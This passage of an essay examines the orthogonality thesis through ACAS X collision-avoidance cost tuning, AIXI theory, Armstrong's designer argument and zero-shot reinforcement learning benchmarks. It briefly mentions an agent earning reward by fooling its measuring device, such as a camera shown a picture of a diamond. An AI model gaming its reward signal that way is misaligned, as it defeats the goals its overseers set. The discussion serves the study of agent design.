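Multiplying the numbers in the last column together gives about 8.7 million situations. For each one, the table lists an expected cost for every advisory the system could give next, including silence, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest cost. In one simulated encounter, the costs were 0.012 for descending, 0.013 for staying silent and 0.020 for climbing, so the system issued an advisory to descend.

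The table stores costs rather than instructions because real aircraft usually fly between the listed values. The system can average the costs in neighbouring rows, but it couldn't average "climb" and "descend". When sensor readings are uncertain, it also averages the costs across the possible situations, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

### Model, costs and solver

The world model describes how aircraft and pilots behave. In the early version, the two aircraft approach head-on and neither turns. Their vertical speeds drift at random until the system gives an advisory. The pilot then waits exactly five seconds and accelerates at a quarter g until the aircraft reaches the advised rate of climb or descent.

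The builders expressed the goal as numerical penalties. A near miss, which means passing within 100 feet vertically in this head-on model, carries a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.01 for an alert, another 0.01 for reversing its direction, and 0.009 for strengthening it. Each second without an alert earns a reward of 0.0001. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose these numbers somewhat arbitrarily, though they deliberately made the penalty for an alert much smaller than the one for a near miss.

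The solver is dynamic programming, which here is backward induction with probabilities. Let J(k, s) be the lowest expected cost from situation s when the calculation looks k seconds ahead. Then J(0, s) = 0, and for every later step

J(k, s) = the smallest, over the available advisories a, of C(s, a) + the average of J(k − 1, s′).

C(s, a) is the immediate cost of giving advisory a in situation s. The average weights each possible next situation s′ by its probability in the model. This is the workshop's equation with costs instead of paperclips and averages instead of guaranteed results. The table took less than a minute to compute on one processor core and filled 263 megabytes.

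The builders did not work out the entries themselves, and some of the entries were surprising. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the best action is sometimes to wait a few seconds, until it is clearer which will end up higher. This delay came out of the calculation, as the longest wins in the chess tables did. TCAS has no such delay, and *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

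Mistakes in the model also get into the table. The early table never starts an alert in the last five seconds before a possible collision, because the pilot in the model responds after a fixed delay, too late for the alert to help. A real pilot might be quicker, so these entries are wrong for real flight even though they are optimal for the model. Later versions replaced the fixed delay with a range of response times.

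### Changing only the costs

A single decision shows what the cost of an alert does. Suppose the chance of a near miss is p if the system stays silent and q if it alerts, and an alert costs c. Alerting is better when c + q is less than p, or in other words when it lowers the chance of a near miss by more than c. At a cost of 0.01, an alert has to remove at least one percentage point of risk to be worth giving. At 0.10 it has to remove ten. (The full calculation also allows for alerting a second later.)

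Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed tables at both costs and tested them on simulated encounters based on nine months of radar recordings. For these tables, they used a cautious form of the solver, which assumes the worst of three versions of the world model at every step.

| System | Cost of an alert | Near misses per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | – | 113 | 92.9% |
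| Computed table | 0.01 | 3 | 96.3% |
| Computed table | 0.10 | 29 | 83.1% |

The two computed tables were produced with the same solver and models, and differ only in the penalty set for issuing an alert. Making that penalty ten times as large led to fewer alerts and about ten times as many near misses, though still far fewer near misses than with TCAS.

Later work changed the costs more thoroughly. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of adjustment in fifteen months. In each round, the team computed a table, ran it through millions of simulated encounters and more than 100,000 recorded ones, compared it with TCAS, and revised the costs.

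| Problem in the early rounds | Change to the costs | Last round compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS | A higher cost for reversing, and an infinite cost for doing it twice | About two thirds fewer |
| More orders to climb or descend than TCAS | A higher cost for alerts, plus a cost that grows with the change in vertical speed | 28% fewer |
| 54% more advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | Adjustments to allow crossings only where they are justified | 53% fewer |

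In simulation, all nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS. The last had a 59% lower risk of collision and issued at most half as many alerts (the paper gives reductions of both 50% and 59%). It strengthened its advisories 6% more often than TCAS because it began with the mildest advice that seemed safe.

The same model and solver can therefore serve a range of goals, and they seem to supply most of the table's competence. If someone chooses the costs carelessly, the solver still returns a table that is very good at something, though perhaps not at what anyone wanted. But if the world model is built carelessly, the table may not be good at anything in real flight, whichever costs the solver uses.

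Some of the tuning probably did more than state the goal, so the division isn't exact. In one early encounter, the system reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds. Pilots find reversals confusing, so adding a cost for them partly expresses what people want. But the ten reversals also failed to resolve the encounter, so the table was doing badly by its original goal too. Banning a second reversal may have made up for a fault in the model or the approximations, in which case some of the table's competence came from the costs.

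Unlike the workshop's accountant, the engineers presumably shared the goal. That gave them a reason to do the work, but their motive isn't an input to the equation, so anyone who entered the same model and costs would get the same table.

### Versions for other aircraft

ACAS X is now a family of systems. Holland and colleagues list four, each with its own optimised tables: Xa for airliners, Xo for special operations such as landing on closely spaced parallel runways, Xu for drones, and Xp for light aircraft and helicopters. There is now also a helicopter version, Xr. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues had already investigated generating the logic automatically from models of the aircraft, its sensors and the intruder, instead of writing it by hand for every combination. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that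 the same approach works for a different goal, keeping drones far enough from other traffic that no aircraft's collision alarm goes off, which may require turns and changes of speed.

The method clearly carries over, but these versions don't isolate the effect of the goal. A light aircraft climbs more slowly than an airliner, and a drone may have different sensors, so the builders had to change the world model as well as the costs. Suicide chess had the same problem. The tables with two different alert costs are a better test, though they cover a much narrower range of goals.

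Airlines are not yet flying with certified ACAS X units. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a standard for Xa and Xo in 2020 and stopped taking applications for new TCAS systems in 2022. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported that the FAA had still not certified a commercial version of ACAS X by spring 2026. In March 2026 the FAA released the orders that allow manufacturers to certify Xu equipment. The standard for Xr was still unfinished.

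Interest in the system grew after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025. The federal accident investigator, the NTSB (2026), recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on all new and existing aircraft already required to carry TCAS, and ACAS Xr on helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports. A House bill, the ALERT Act, would set up a committee to develop recommendations for requiring ACAS Xa, according to a House Armed Services Committee summary. House and Senate committees reached a final agreement on aviation safety legislation in December 2026, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026).

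Xa might not have prevented the Washington collision, which happened about 300 feet above the ground. Below 1,000 feet, it gives no orders to climb or descend. The designers kept this rule from TCAS so that crews would find the two systems alike. Xr has a mode that works at lower altitudes by treating the ground as another intruder.

### A model built for a purpose

No choice of costs could have made the 2011 table avoid the ground, because height above the ground isn't one of its five quantities. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos mention the remedy of adding that height to the model and heavily penalizing descent when it is low. But each added quantity multiplies the size of the table. One with 21 values would increase it from 8.7 million situations to 183 million. They therefore advise including only the relevant quantities, and the goal determines which those are.

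A serious objection to counting the world model as neutral is that people chose its contents with collisions in mind, even though it doesn't state the goal. It has nothing about fuel, weather or the destination, so the solver could not use it to plan a cheap or punctual flight.

The trouble can arise even with a goal close to the original. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X did worse than TCAS in one category, aircraft approaching parallel runways, where it issued 10,363 advisories against TCAS's 7,580. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute this to their model, which did not explicitly include parallel approaches because they carry little risk unless somebody makes a mistake. The omission made sense for preventing collisions, but it left the model poorly suited to avoiding unnecessary advisories. The team turned to a separate table, Xo, for those approaches.

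Completely reversing the goal would expose other assumptions. Suppose somebody changed the cost of a near miss from 1 to −1, so that the solver returned a table for causing near misses. All five quantities would still matter and the calculation would run as before. The table would be optimal under the model but would probably perform quite poorly in flight, because the model treats the other aircraft as drifting at random, whereas a real pilot would try to get away from a pursuer. The model also assumes that one's own pilot obeys. According to FAA figures in The Air Current, only 65% of pilots comply with TCAS orders to climb and 70% with orders to descend, even though those orders are meant to save their lives.

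The early table assumed that neither aircraft would turn, yet it had far fewer near misses than TCAS in encounters based on radar recordings, where aircraft do turn. This is evidence that the method can work despite errors in the model, at least for the goal its builders had in mind. It doesn't show how well the model would serve another goal.

Christiano's worry about behaviour that nobody can redirect to a new goal partly applies here, because the goal shaped the choice of what to model before anyone wrote down a cost function. A defender of the strong form of the orthogonality thesis can answer that building a new model is part of the work of achieving a new goal, whoever wants it achieved. This seems right, but it means that ACAS X is direct evidence only about goals that can be expressed in its model. A fairer test would use a world model that a system had learned before anyone chose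 its goal.

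## A designer with unlimited computing power

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate, so no engineer has to decide what its world model should contain. Nobody can build AIXI, but defenders of the orthogonality thesis use it to argue that a designer with unlimited computing power could make a capable agent for any goal.

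### How AIXI chooses an action

In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), an agent acts at each step and then receives an input, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. If it knew which program was producing its inputs, it could try every policy against that program and keep the best. AIXI doesn't know, so it considers every program that fits its experience so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. At each step it takes the first action of the policy p that maximises

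Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q).

The sum runs over every program q that would have produced the inputs so far in response to the agent's actions. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. V(p, q) is the total reward that policy p would collect from now on if q were the true world.

Suppose an AIXI agent runs the three-turn workshop and knows that each paperclip earns one point, but has never tried building. Two programs fit its experience. In one, building doubles the number of machines, and in the other, building destroys them. If the doubling program is 10 bits long and the destroying program is 12, the doubling program gets four times the weight. Building first yields four paperclips or none, for a weighted average of 3.2. Making paperclips on every turn yields three in either world, so AIXI builds first.

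According to *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 account of the theory, this agent is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. Hutter gives an example in which the first action leads either to reward forever or to none ever again, and nothing indicates which, so any first action forfeits all later reward in some environment.

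### Where the goal comes in

The reward is the only part of the formula that depends on the goal. To make AIXI pursue paperclips, somebody would attach a device that counts them and sends AIXI a reward based on the count. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that minimizing reward is just as hard as maximizing it, since replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other. So nothing in AIXI's design favors one reward signal over another, even when the two are opposites.

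However, a reward signal is not quite the same as a goal. Yudkowsky writes in the Arbital article that it would not be easy to adapt this kind of agent to care about creating massive diamonds in its environment. If a camera measures the diamonds, a good enough picture of a diamond earns the same reward as a real one. Armstrong's employee had the same weakness, because the employee could satisfy the subroutine by fooling it.

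*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), an early reply, proposed scoring the agent's inferred model of its environment instead of its inputs directly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) removed the reward signal. In its framework, environments produce only observations, and a utility function scores the whole history of actions and observations. This admits many more goals, though a history still contains only what the agent has done and observed.

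The 2025 paper also found that some goals have no best policy. Suppose an agent scores only once, when it first presses a button, and pressing at step t scores 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 scores 0.9 and at step 100 scores 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing scores nothing. The paper rules out such cases by requiring utility functions to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference. The table argument avoids them by allowing only finitely many situations. These cases barely weaken a thesis about "more or less any" goal, because an agent that waits a thousand steps scores 0.999, just short of the upper limit of 1.

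### An agent nobody can compute

AIXI's weights depend on which programs would have produced its experience. Some programs run forever without producing another output, and no general method can identify all of them. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a computer cannot even approach AIXI's choices by running longer and revising its answers, partly because no procedure can always determine whether two actions are exactly tied. A computer could approach the choices of a version that accepts slightly worse actions, but nobody would know when its answers had become reliable.

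No computer can run AIXI, but a lookup table can match or nearly match its performance. If AIXI has a fixed lifetime and finitely many possible inputs and actions, its policy is a finite list, and some program contains that list. Even without a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter show that a table of AIXI's first k actions performs almost as well as AIXI if later rewards count for less. For example, if each step counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, all the steps after the 44th together carry less than 1% of the total weight. The table would be extremely competent, but it couldn't be built in the obvious way, by running AIXI on a computer.

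Hutter's computable version, AIXI-tl, searches through candidate agents, which are programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps of computation per action. Each program proposes an action and estimates how much reward it will collect.

1. Search every possible proof up to some chosen length for proofs that a particular program never overestimates its own expected reward.
2. Keep the programs that have such a proof and are short enough.
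3. Before each action, run them all, and cut off any that exceed the time limit.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

Judged by these estimates, AIXI-tl does at least as well as any program that meets the limits and has a short enough proof. It may do worse than a program that acts well but whose performance can't be proved. It starts with an enormous search for proofs, and then each action takes time proportional to 2^l × t. If l is 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, it has about 10^30 programs to run before every action. Hutter thinks a direct implementation is possible for toy problems at best.

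### The machine that interprets the programs

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, the choice of language is a choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This choice makes only a limited difference to pure prediction, but Leike and Hutter prove that it can make AIXI perform very badly.

The workshop gives a mild example. In a second language, the doubling program is still 10 bits long but the destroying program is only 11, so doubling has just twice the weight of destroying. Building first now yields 2.7 paperclips on average, fewer than the three from making paperclips every time, so the agent never builds. If building really does double the machines, the agent gets only three paperclips and never finds out that it could have had four.

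Leike and Hutter's worst case works the same way. They take any computable policy, however bad, and choose a machine on which AIXI starts out nearly certain that disobeying the policy means zero reward forever. Suppose this hypothesis has 20 times the weight of all the others together, and the largest possible reward is 1. Disobeying is then worth at most 1/21, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than about 0.05 from obeying. While it obeys, it never sees evidence against the threat. On a task of predicting coin-like bits, AIXI could get stuck with a policy that is right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

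Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, uses this dependence to argue that orthogonality is false. He treats the machine as a kind of body, because it interprets everything the software does. In his view, intelligence depends on the body and bodies favour some goals over others, so intelligence and goals are not independent. Bennett's *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) had already called the idea of intelligent software flawed, because what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it.

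His second step is true of the workshop, where the second language handicaps the paperclip agent but not an agent that wants machines. The agent that wants machines still builds, because building on every turn yields 5.3 machines on average and never building leaves it with one. If building does double the machines, this agent ends up with all eight, while the paperclip agent gets only three quarters of its best possible score.

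But the handicap disappears if we go back to the first language, and the orthogonality thesis requires only one good agent for each goal. Bennett holds that every policy can be optimal with the right body. If so, the best policy for making paperclips also has a body that suits it. His argument seems to count against a different claim, that goals can be swapped freely inside a fixed body.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) answers the hardware argument by pointing out that one computer can replace another without changing the result of a computation. This is true, but it doesn't address the point about AIXI, whose definition includes a choice of universal machine. That choice determines which programs count as short, whatever hardware runs the agent.

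More exploration is a better remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current weight, and acts as if it were true. With this method, our second workshop agent would sometimes try building. Exploration can also be dangerous, since building would destroy the machines in the other world.

### Armstrong's designer

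Armstrong calls AIXI the best possible agent for any goal that someone can measure and turn into a reward. Leike and Hutter's results make that claim look too strong. Armstrong also describes an oracle, a supercomputer outside the universe that uses the laws of physics to compute what will happen. A designer like this avoids the difficulty because it knows which world it is dealing with and doesn't need to weigh programs by length. Armstrong's oracle only answers an agent's questions, whereas in this argument an unlimited agent builds another agent.

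1. Imagine an agent with unlimited computing power and final goal G.
2. It sets out to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G.
3. With its vast intelligence, it finds the most effective one.
4. So a highly intelligent AI with goal G could exist in our world, even though its designer could not.

This designer shares the goal of the agent it builds, unlike the accountant, who fills in a table for a fee. The agent could also cope with new situations, so the objection that a table can't adapt doesn't apply to it.

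Armstrong lists what someone must believe in order to deny the thesis for a goal G.

1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years and enormous knowledge of AI.
4. Such a society could not achieve G itself, if we count the society as an algorithm.
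5. The same goes for every possible alien society.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, could produce an efficient intelligence that follows G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one either.

He finds all of these claims extraordinarily strong, and thinks the fourth runs against everything we know about human nature. A society can be motivated to pursue a strange goal, but if it does so under threat, its final goal may be survival. Someone who distinguishes serving G from wanting G could accept claim 1 and reject claim 4.

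Armstrong says that the later claims all follow from the first. They don't imply the first, however. For instance, the argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* supports something like claim 7 for many goals but doesn't settle claim 1.

The list is a good way to gauge one's confidence in claim 1. The designer adds no evidence, because if no efficient AI with goal G is possible, the designer will fail however much computing power it has. Armstrong assumes that claim 1 is false when he assumes in step 3 that the most effective AI is also highly intelligent.

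### The best program of a given size

There are fewer than 2^(l+1) programs of at most l bits, so once we fix the computer, the time allowed and the starting situation, the designer will always find one that is best for G, just as one table must be best. This holds even if the goal is to press the button as late as possible.

The best program available for one goal may be terrible even when the best program for another is perfect. Suppose the size limit is so tight that a workshop program can hold only one rule, "always build" or "always make". If the goal is machines, the designer returns "always build", which is the best possible program of any size. If the goal is paperclips, the designer returns "always make", which yields three of a possible four over three turns. Over a hundred turns it yields 100 paperclips, while a program that could count the turns and make paperclips only on the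 last one would yield about 6 × 10^29.

This gap is not evidence against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, because making paperclips requires a longer program here. A one-rule agent that wanted machines and made paperclips for pay couldn't count turns either. To test the strong form, we should compare how well the best program for G does at G with the best that any program of the same size could do at G for pay.

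The best program for G is very unlikely to make fewer paperclips than a paid program. A program that merely believes it will be paid can do whatever the paid program does to make paperclips. If it fits the size limit, it is one of the designer's candidates, so the program the designer chooses makes at least as many paperclips.

The designer selects programs for their results, not their motives, so the winner might be a program that wants money and has a false belief about how to get it. That program would still pass Armstrong's informal test for having paperclips as a goal. But someone who doubts that a clever mind could *care* about paperclips will want an example without the false belief.

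A single efficient goal-neutral planner would be enough to establish the thesis for an enormous range of goals. Suppose such a planner takes 900,000 bits and the limit is a million. The designer could then return the planner with any goal written into it that can be described in up to 100,000 bits, or about 12,500 characters of text. The best program for each of those goals must do at least as well as the planner with that goal written in.

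We cannot learn from unlimited search whether such a planner exists. AIXI-tl does not favor any reward signal over another, and its own program can be quite short. But it needs about 2^l times as long to choose each action as the programs it competes with.

Armstrong's designer can stay outside the universe, but a working AI it builds would also have to survive in the world it plans for. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* points out that AIXI's hypotheses put the agent behind a barrier that only inputs and actions can cross, whereas a real AIXI-tl would be a physical object that its surroundings could affect.

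### Who has to explain the difference

Yudkowsky accepts that the known formulas for agents with a free choice of goal use huge amounts of computing power, but he asks why efficiency should favour some goals over others. Anyone who holds that every AI will end up valuing all sapient life must claim that researchers can make these formulas efficient for agents that protect sapient life, and that nobody could ever do so for agents that make paperclips. He knows of no reason to believe this. Armstrong has a similar aim, and says his paper succeeds if it forces his opponents to offer positive arguments instead of treating their view as the default.

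This is quite persuasive against anyone who thinks kindness is the favoured goal, since counting paperclips looks easier than working out what is good for every sapient being. It is less persuasive against someone who expects, for non-moral reasons, that some goals are easier to pursue efficiently than others. We know so little about how efficient minds work that not knowing of an obstacle is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

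Hutter's code-breaking example shows that we can learn little about efficiency from a theory without time limits. Given an encrypted message and the public key used to encrypt it, AIXI needs almost no further information to recover the original, because a very short program can do it by finding the key's prime factors. That program would take far too long to be practical. Hutter deliberately separated how much an agent has to observe from how much it has to compute, and he credits this separation for his theory's elegance.

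Hutter also raises a doubt that could help the sceptic. Evolution had enormous computing power, and it may have stored information in our genes that no short, clever program could rediscover in reasonable time. In that case, he writes, nobody could derive an efficient algorithm from a simple formal definition of AI. If efficient minds depend on such information, and evolution gathered it by selecting for survival, it might help with some goals much more than with others. Yudkowsky's aliens suggest a reply, since the people they paid could use their evolved abilities to make paperclips. That reply is good for paperclips, but perhaps not for goals much further from anything our ancestors did.

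### The price of serving every goal

*Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) gives a reason to expect unevenness. A planner with a separate world model and reward function can switch goals freely, as backward induction did in the workshop, but planning afresh at every step takes a great deal of computation. Builders of AI systems therefore often train a system to go straight from a situation to an action, or to an estimate of how good the situation is. This takes much less computation, but the trained system may be useless for another goal, and it may never learn facts that only the other goal would need. The rule "always build" is an extreme case, since it takes no planning and gets no paperclips.

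The essay presents this as a case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show roughly that no method beats all others on average across all possible problems. That seems to overstate what the theorems show. As *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes, intelligence only has to suit problems that arise in worlds with regularities. The same physics governs making paperclips and counting sand, so one planner could exploit the same regularities for both. Flexibility may well require more resources, but the theorems don't establish how much more.

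Readers of the forum version objected that the orthogonality thesis had never implied this kind of flexibility. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, where somebody could build a capable system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where one system could switch between goals while operating. The cost argument applies only to orthogonality at runtime. The author agreed that the distinction shouldn't have been in a footnote and moved it into the main text.

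Armstrong's designer needs only orthogonality in design, so it can return one specialised program for paperclips and a completely different one for sand. But if specialised programs are much better than flexible ones, the minimum level of competence that a goal-neutral planner guarantees may be very low. The quality of the best program for each goal would then depend on which shortcuts exist for that goal, and nobody has shown that these shortcuts are equally good for all goals.

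Richens, Everitt and Abel prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent that can generalise to a wide enough range of multi-step tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The model must become more accurate as the agent performs better or takes on more complex goals. A specialised agent may not need one.

An agent can also be general in design and specialised in operation. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIQI, a theoretical agent that, unlike AIXI, has no separate model of its environment to plan with. It learns to predict how much reward will follow each action over a fixed number of steps. The same design accepts any reward signal, but AIQI's predictions are about the signal it was given. If somebody changed that signal from rewarding paperclips to rewarding machines halfway through AIQI's lifetime, it would have to relearn most of its predictions.

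## Learning systems that are given their goal after training

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed several systems that learn how their environment works before anyone gives them a goal, whereas the builders of ACAS X already had collisions in mind when they chose what to model. The researchers did so partly because people who train machines tend to revise the rewards by trial and error.

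A system that is given its goal after training has no goal in common, while it is learning, with the policy it will later produce. If it then serves some goals well and others badly, we can ask why.

### Exploring before anyone names a goal

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues divide the learner's task into two phases. In the exploration phase, the learner acts in an unknown environment and records the result of each action, without receiving any rewards. In the planning phase, it is given a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and has to find a good policy using only its records.

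Suppose a learner in the three-turn workshop does not know what *build* and *make* do. The learner can try both actions in all six situations in six well-chosen plays. It can then run backward induction for paperclips, machines or any other score on those situations and actions, without playing again.

In the workshop, taking the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Jin and colleagues allow random results and situations that are hard to reach. A learner that acts at random can take exponentially long to reach such situations, so their method explores deliberately.

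1. For each situation, treat reaching it as a temporary goal, and use an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
2. Follow these policies, picking one at random for each run, and record what happens.
3. Estimate from the records how likely each result of each action is.
4. When somebody names a reward function, plan for it using these estimates.

Let S be the number of situations, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in a run, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. With high probability, the method finds policies whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. Apart from constants, logarithms and a term that matters less when ε is small, the number of exploratory runs it needs is

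H⁵ × S² × A / ε².

The guarantee covers any number of reward functions at once, even if someone chooses each one after seeing the results of the earlier ones. Jin and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least about H² × S² × A / ε² runs. A learner that knows the reward function in advance needs only about H² × S × A / ε². If we ignore the powers of H, exploring an environment with 1,000 situations well enough to handle every possible goal takes about as many runs as learning 1,000 goals one at a time.

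This is strong evidence of neutrality within small worlds. Nobody's purpose shaped the world model, and the same records work for every reward function. But the method needs a list of all the situations, and the resources it needs grow with the square of their number, so it is wholly impractical for anything like a whole world.

The margin ε can also conceal a failure. Jin and colleagues give the example of a place that no policy reaches more than once in a million runs. If a goal awards points only for reaching that place, a policy that never tries scores only slightly less than the best policy. It therefore satisfies the guarantee, even though it would be useless to someone who cared only about getting there.

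### Turning a new reward into a policy

Planning afresh for every goal also takes a lot of computation. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) presents a method, the forward-backward representation, meant to produce a policy for any new reward function almost immediately, without planning. This is now called zero-shot reinforcement learning, because the system gets no practice at the goal. The method represents where each policy leads separately from the reward for being there.

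In the workshop, the policy "build, build, make" passes through the situations with one, two and four machines, whatever the goal is. Once we know which situations a policy visits and what it does in them, we can score it for any goal by adding up the rewards.

A large environment has too many policies for anyone to list all their visits, so neural networks learn a compressed description. Each situation s′ gets a list of d numbers, B(s′), which describes the ways of reaching it. Each combination of a current situation s, an action a and a policy label z gets another list of d numbers, F(s, a, z), which describes where that policy will lead. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives F · B, an estimate of how much time the policy will spend in s′, relative to how often s′ appears in the training data. (Later visits count for less.)

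When somebody names a reward function r, the system computes

z = the average of r(s) × B(s) over recorded situations.

In each situation, it then takes the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z) · z.

This works because a policy's expected total reward is the time it spends in each situation multiplied by the reward there, summed over all situations. If F · B gives the times correctly, that sum equals F · z. The system therefore chooses the action with the highest expected total, and a policy that does this in every situation is optimal. Touati and Ollivier prove that perfect training produces an optimal policy for every bounded reward function. If training is imperfect, the possible loss grows in proportion to the error.

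Specifying a new goal then requires only arithmetic. To reach one place while avoiding another, the system starts with B for the first place and subtracts a multiple of B for the second. Touati and Ollivier's agents succeeded at this in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, although no place was forbidden during training.

Perfect training requires d to be about as large as the number of situation-action pairs, so the description is not much shorter than a table. In practice, Touati and Ollivier used around 100 numbers for Ms. Pac-Man, and a list that short has to leave out some information about the goal. Any reward function that is uncorrelated with B gets z = 0, as if no goal had been given.

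Four places in a row are enough to show the problem. Suppose d is 1 and B assigns them the numbers −3, −1, 1 and 3.

| Goal: one point for being at | z if B is −3, −1, 1, 3 | z if B is 1, −1, −1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The left end | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| The right end | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Either end | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either middle place | 0 | −0.5 |

With these numbers, the system can tell left from right but not the ends from the middle. With 1, −1, −1 and 1, the reverse is true. Neither pair of goals is harder in itself, but the system serves a goal badly if its description leaves out the feature the goal depends on.

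Touati and Ollivier expected training to keep large-scale features and blur local ones. In one maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal.

### A simulated body with 45 goals

The most detailed comparison of goals comes from *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, a 2025 paper from Meta. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated human body with 23 moving parts, whose position and motion take 358 numbers to describe. The controller learned forward-backward representations over 30 million steps of practice, without any of the rewards used in the test. It also had about 29 hours of recorded human movement, which the training pushed its policies to resemble.

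The researchers then tested the controller on 45 reward functions, for goals such as walking backwards, raising one hand or doing a handstand. Each function gave up to one point per step for 300 steps. For comparison, they trained a standard reinforcement learning program, TD3, from scratch on each reward and kept the best of five runs. The controller needed about 12 seconds to work out a policy and carry it out. On average, the controller, which had 25 million parameters, earned 61% of TD3's score, and a larger version with 288 million earned 72%. The smaller controller's results varied widely between goals.

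| Kind of goal | Number of goals | TD3's average score | Controller's average score | Controller as a share of TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 274 | 245 | 89% |
| Walking and running upright | 8 | 251 | 219 | 87% |
| Sitting, lying and other ground poses | 6 | 275 | 194 | 71% |
| Moving while crouched | 4 | 271 | 179 | 67% |
| Holding the hands at set heights | 9 | 267 | 153 | 57% |
| Crawling | 8 | 211 | 75 | 48% |
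| Spinning | 6 | 252 | 108 | 40% |
| Jumping | 1 | 91 | 35 | 38% |
| Handstand | 1 | 251 | 41 | 16% |

(The shares are averages over goals, so they can differ from the ratio of the average scores.)

The controller's results also sometimes differed widely between similar goals. It scored 90% as high as TD3 at holding one face-down crawling position, but only 8% as high at moving forward in that position. At standing, it matched TD3 with both hands low, but scored 33% as high with both hands at a middle height and 75% as high with both hands high.

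The training method has since worked outside simulation. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a controller that runs on a real humanoid robot. The controller is also based on forward-backward representations, and it can take a motion, a target pose or a reward as its goal without retraining.

### Why some goals go badly

TD3 used one learning method for all 45 rewards and earned 251 points for handstands, as many as for walking, so the goals themselves are not the main problem. Its low score for jumping probably reflects the reward, since nobody can stay at the top of a jump for 300 steps. TD3 is therefore better evidence than the controller that competence can serve different goals, though it has to learn each one from scratch.

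For the same reason, the controller's failures don't count against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. An agent that had always wanted to do handstands could practise them. The controller fails because it had to learn without knowing the goal, a disadvantage of generality like the one Jin and colleagues measured.

The training data probably explain a good part of the variation, since people walk far more often than they stand on their hands. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the controller struggles with problems far from the recorded movements, including those on the ground. The builders also made training favor the recorded movements, hoping to reserve the network's capacity for meaningful tasks. Human judges found the controller more natural than TD3 in 83% of comparisons and less natural in only 4%. The preference for human movement therefore worked as intended, but it also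 means the constructor was not fully goal-neutral.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that forward-backward systems predicted far more reward than they earned, and that the size of the error depended on the amount and quality of their data.

Compression also causes errors. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that whenever d is smaller than the number of pairs of situation and action, the system's estimates will be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some reward functions. More training cannot remove this error. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. It notes that a reward avoids this error if the system can build it exactly from the features it has learned, but that many rewards people want may not be of this kind. The controller's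 trouble with hands at a middle height looks like blurring caused by compression, because that goal requires each wrist to stay within a band 20 centimetres wide, whereas "low" and "high" cover much wider ranges.

Scores also depend on chance. When the goal was to have both hands at a middle height, the controller averaged 87 points with a standard deviation of 98 across runs. Only the random choices differed between these runs, so the goal cannot explain why some went well and others badly.

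Some of the trouble comes from the learning method. The policies in a forward-backward system depend on F, and F describes where those policies lead, so whenever one changes, the other has to be updated. Zheng and colleagues trained such a system in a world with only three situations, where they could calculate the right answers. It still had noticeable errors after 100,000 training steps. They then tried a simpler version, which learns where one fixed policy leads and improves on that policy once, and its errors in the same world fell almost to zero.

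In larger tests, the ranking of methods changed with the task. Two of the rival methods, ICVF and HILP, learn how far each situation is from a goal. The scores below are comparable only within a row.

| Tasks | Forward-backward | Simpler version | ICVF | HILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
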